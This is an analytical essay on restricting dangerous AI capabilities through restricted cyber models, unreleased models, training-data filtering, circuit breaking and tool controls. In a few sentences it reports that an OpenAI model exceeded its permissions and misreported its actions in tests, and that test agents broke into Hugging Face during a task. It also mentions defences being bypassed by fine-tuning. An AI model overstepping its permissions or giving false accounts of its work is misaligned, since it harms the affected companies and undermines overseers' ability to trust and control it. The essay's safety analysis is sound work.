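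OpenAI's tests of skill suggest that restricting GPT-5.6-Cyber withholds less of the capability than these figures imply. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at finding unknown flaws and judging their severity, and at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark. But Sol did better on a harder exploit benchmark, ExploitBench, under its standard limit of 300 turns, and on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on the reporting test because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol presumably refused less often on these benchmarks than on the advanced requests.

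Much of the skill is therefore in the general model, and the further training mostly made the model more likely to use it, just as an adapter can elicit knowledge already in a base model.

The next restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, may have more skill of its own. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. Relaying reporting from November 2026, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". If so, restricting GPT-6 Cyber withholds some real ability, though the evidence comes from OpenAI's internal benchmarks.

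Restricted access can still cover many people. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among the organisations the company supplies. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use, requires legal attestations and has told individual account holders to use hardware security keys. A company that switched on a virology module for approved users would need similar checks, because anyone who took over an approved account would also get the module.

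### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can also decide not to release a model at all. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, because of safety concerns rather than to withhold a particular skill. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

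Not releasing a model denies the public more than any refusal or classifier does, because they can't send it a prompt at all. The company still has the model, though. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will keep refining the underlying model, which may contribute to later versions of GPT-6. Riley recounts that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task.

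OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of Astra and similar models inside the company, and it encrypts their saved weights. Removable parts might reduce the risks of internal use, which cancelling a release doesn't do. If a company could detach most of a model's hacking ability, its staff could use the reduced model for ordinary work and run the full one only under tight controls. They would still need the full model for cyber evaluations, which is where the July incident began.

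### Filtering as company practice

All of these measures leave the knowledge in the model. Data filtering is meant to keep it out from the start. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which Anthropic published in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained one model with those documents and one without.

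On questions from WMDP, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of the original margin that survived was

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 67\%$$

Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, with no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities. The result is modest, partly because even the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge and partly because they chose a threshold that protected other abilities. They also found that a classifier that does well on test documents can work badly as a filter. Adding a second check by a larger model, which had the best score on artificial examples, slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge.

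O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more heavily. They removed any document with at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strongest filter discarded about 8% of the main training documents. They tested the models by scoring each possible answer separately instead of showing all four together, because a model can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right by always picking the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

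A filter can also remove only parts of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens about medicine. It reports that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters would need about 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered one to do equally well on medical text. The effect was stronger in larger models.

It is hard to know how much companies filter the training data for the models they sell. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model it released in 2025 mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers who mention filtering give no precise details of what they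 removed or how they checked the result.

Anthropic lists classification among the methods it used to clean and filter the data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but doesn't say there which subjects it removed. It also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so plenty of relevant knowledge evidently remained after any filtering.

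O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. Dangerous virology may fit that description, but finding software vulnerabilities depends heavily on programming skill. A model trained without any text about hacking might therefore still be able to find vulnerabilities, and a removable cybersecurity module would have the same problem.

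### Answers in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a document that a user gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the model trained on unfiltered data.

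This clearly fails the no-resupply condition. The filter had prevented most of the target text from influencing any of the model's weights, yet a single paragraph was enough to supply the answer. The condition would fail in the same way for a model with an expert disabled or an adapter detached.

The test is limited because every abstract contained the answer to its question. A model that can find a fact in a paragraph might be unable to combine twenty papers into a working procedure, or to notice that one of them leaves out a step. A better test would give a filtered model and an unfiltered model the same collection of papers and a task that requires several of them. Any difference in performance would show how much protection the filter still provides once the user has the documents.

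Declining to deploy a virology service has the same weakness if the user can turn to a general assistant. Withholding the service would work better if the provider's other services were all narrow. A translation service given a virology paper, for example, should return the same paper in another language, and the user would learn only what was already in it. Most of that protection disappears if the service is a general model instructed to translate, because a user may be able to get the model to ignore its instructions.

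O'Brien and colleagues found one method, circuit breaking, that helped when the answer was in the prompt. It trains LoRA adapters to scramble a model's internal activations on text about the target subject. Filtered models with this addition resisted answering the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The method therefore blocks a use of the model that filtering leaves open, though it would presumably also hinder a doctor who wanted help with the same paper. Neither circuit breaking nor any combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker with the weights who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts with the questions.

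### Search tools and restricted libraries

If the model has a search tool, the user doesn't even have to find the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model then adds little, because the user could use the same search engine directly. This seems right for a single fact, but less convincing for an agent that can run a hundred searches, compare the results and explain them to somebody who didn't know which terms to look for. Such an agent might save a beginner weeks of reading, even if it had learned no virology in training.

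A company that hosts the model can switch off the search tool or screen the pages it returns. It would have to do one or the other no matter how it had withheld the capability, because the missing information may be online. Users who run the model themselves can attach any tools they like.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies could take advantage of this by serving one filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a library of dual-use documents only for trusted users. The library would act as a removable module. Detaching it would leave no trace of the documents in the weights, and adding or withdrawing a paper would require no training. This would work best for information that isn't public, because an untrusted user could find a published paper elsewhere and paste it in. It would also work only for knowledge that can be written down, so it couldn't easily replace the practised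 skill at long tasks that makes Mythos or Astra good at cybersecurity.

### Other companies' models

A user who can't get a capability from one company may be able to get it from another. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers argue the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and use those.

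How serious this is depends on how far behind those models are. O'Brien and colleagues, citing work from 2024, wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that is roughly right, a company that withholds a new capability denies it to a determined user for about a year at most, unless the developers of open models withhold it too. This is true whether the company disabled an expert, detached an adapter or never deployed the service, because the user gets the substitute from another developer.

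A delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners have patched them. An attacker who gets an equally capable model next year will find those flaws fixed on any computer with the update. Drexler similarly suggests that developers build and deploy security systems early. Defenders would find it harder to use a delay this well in virology, where preparing for a new pathogen can mean developing and distributing a vaccine.
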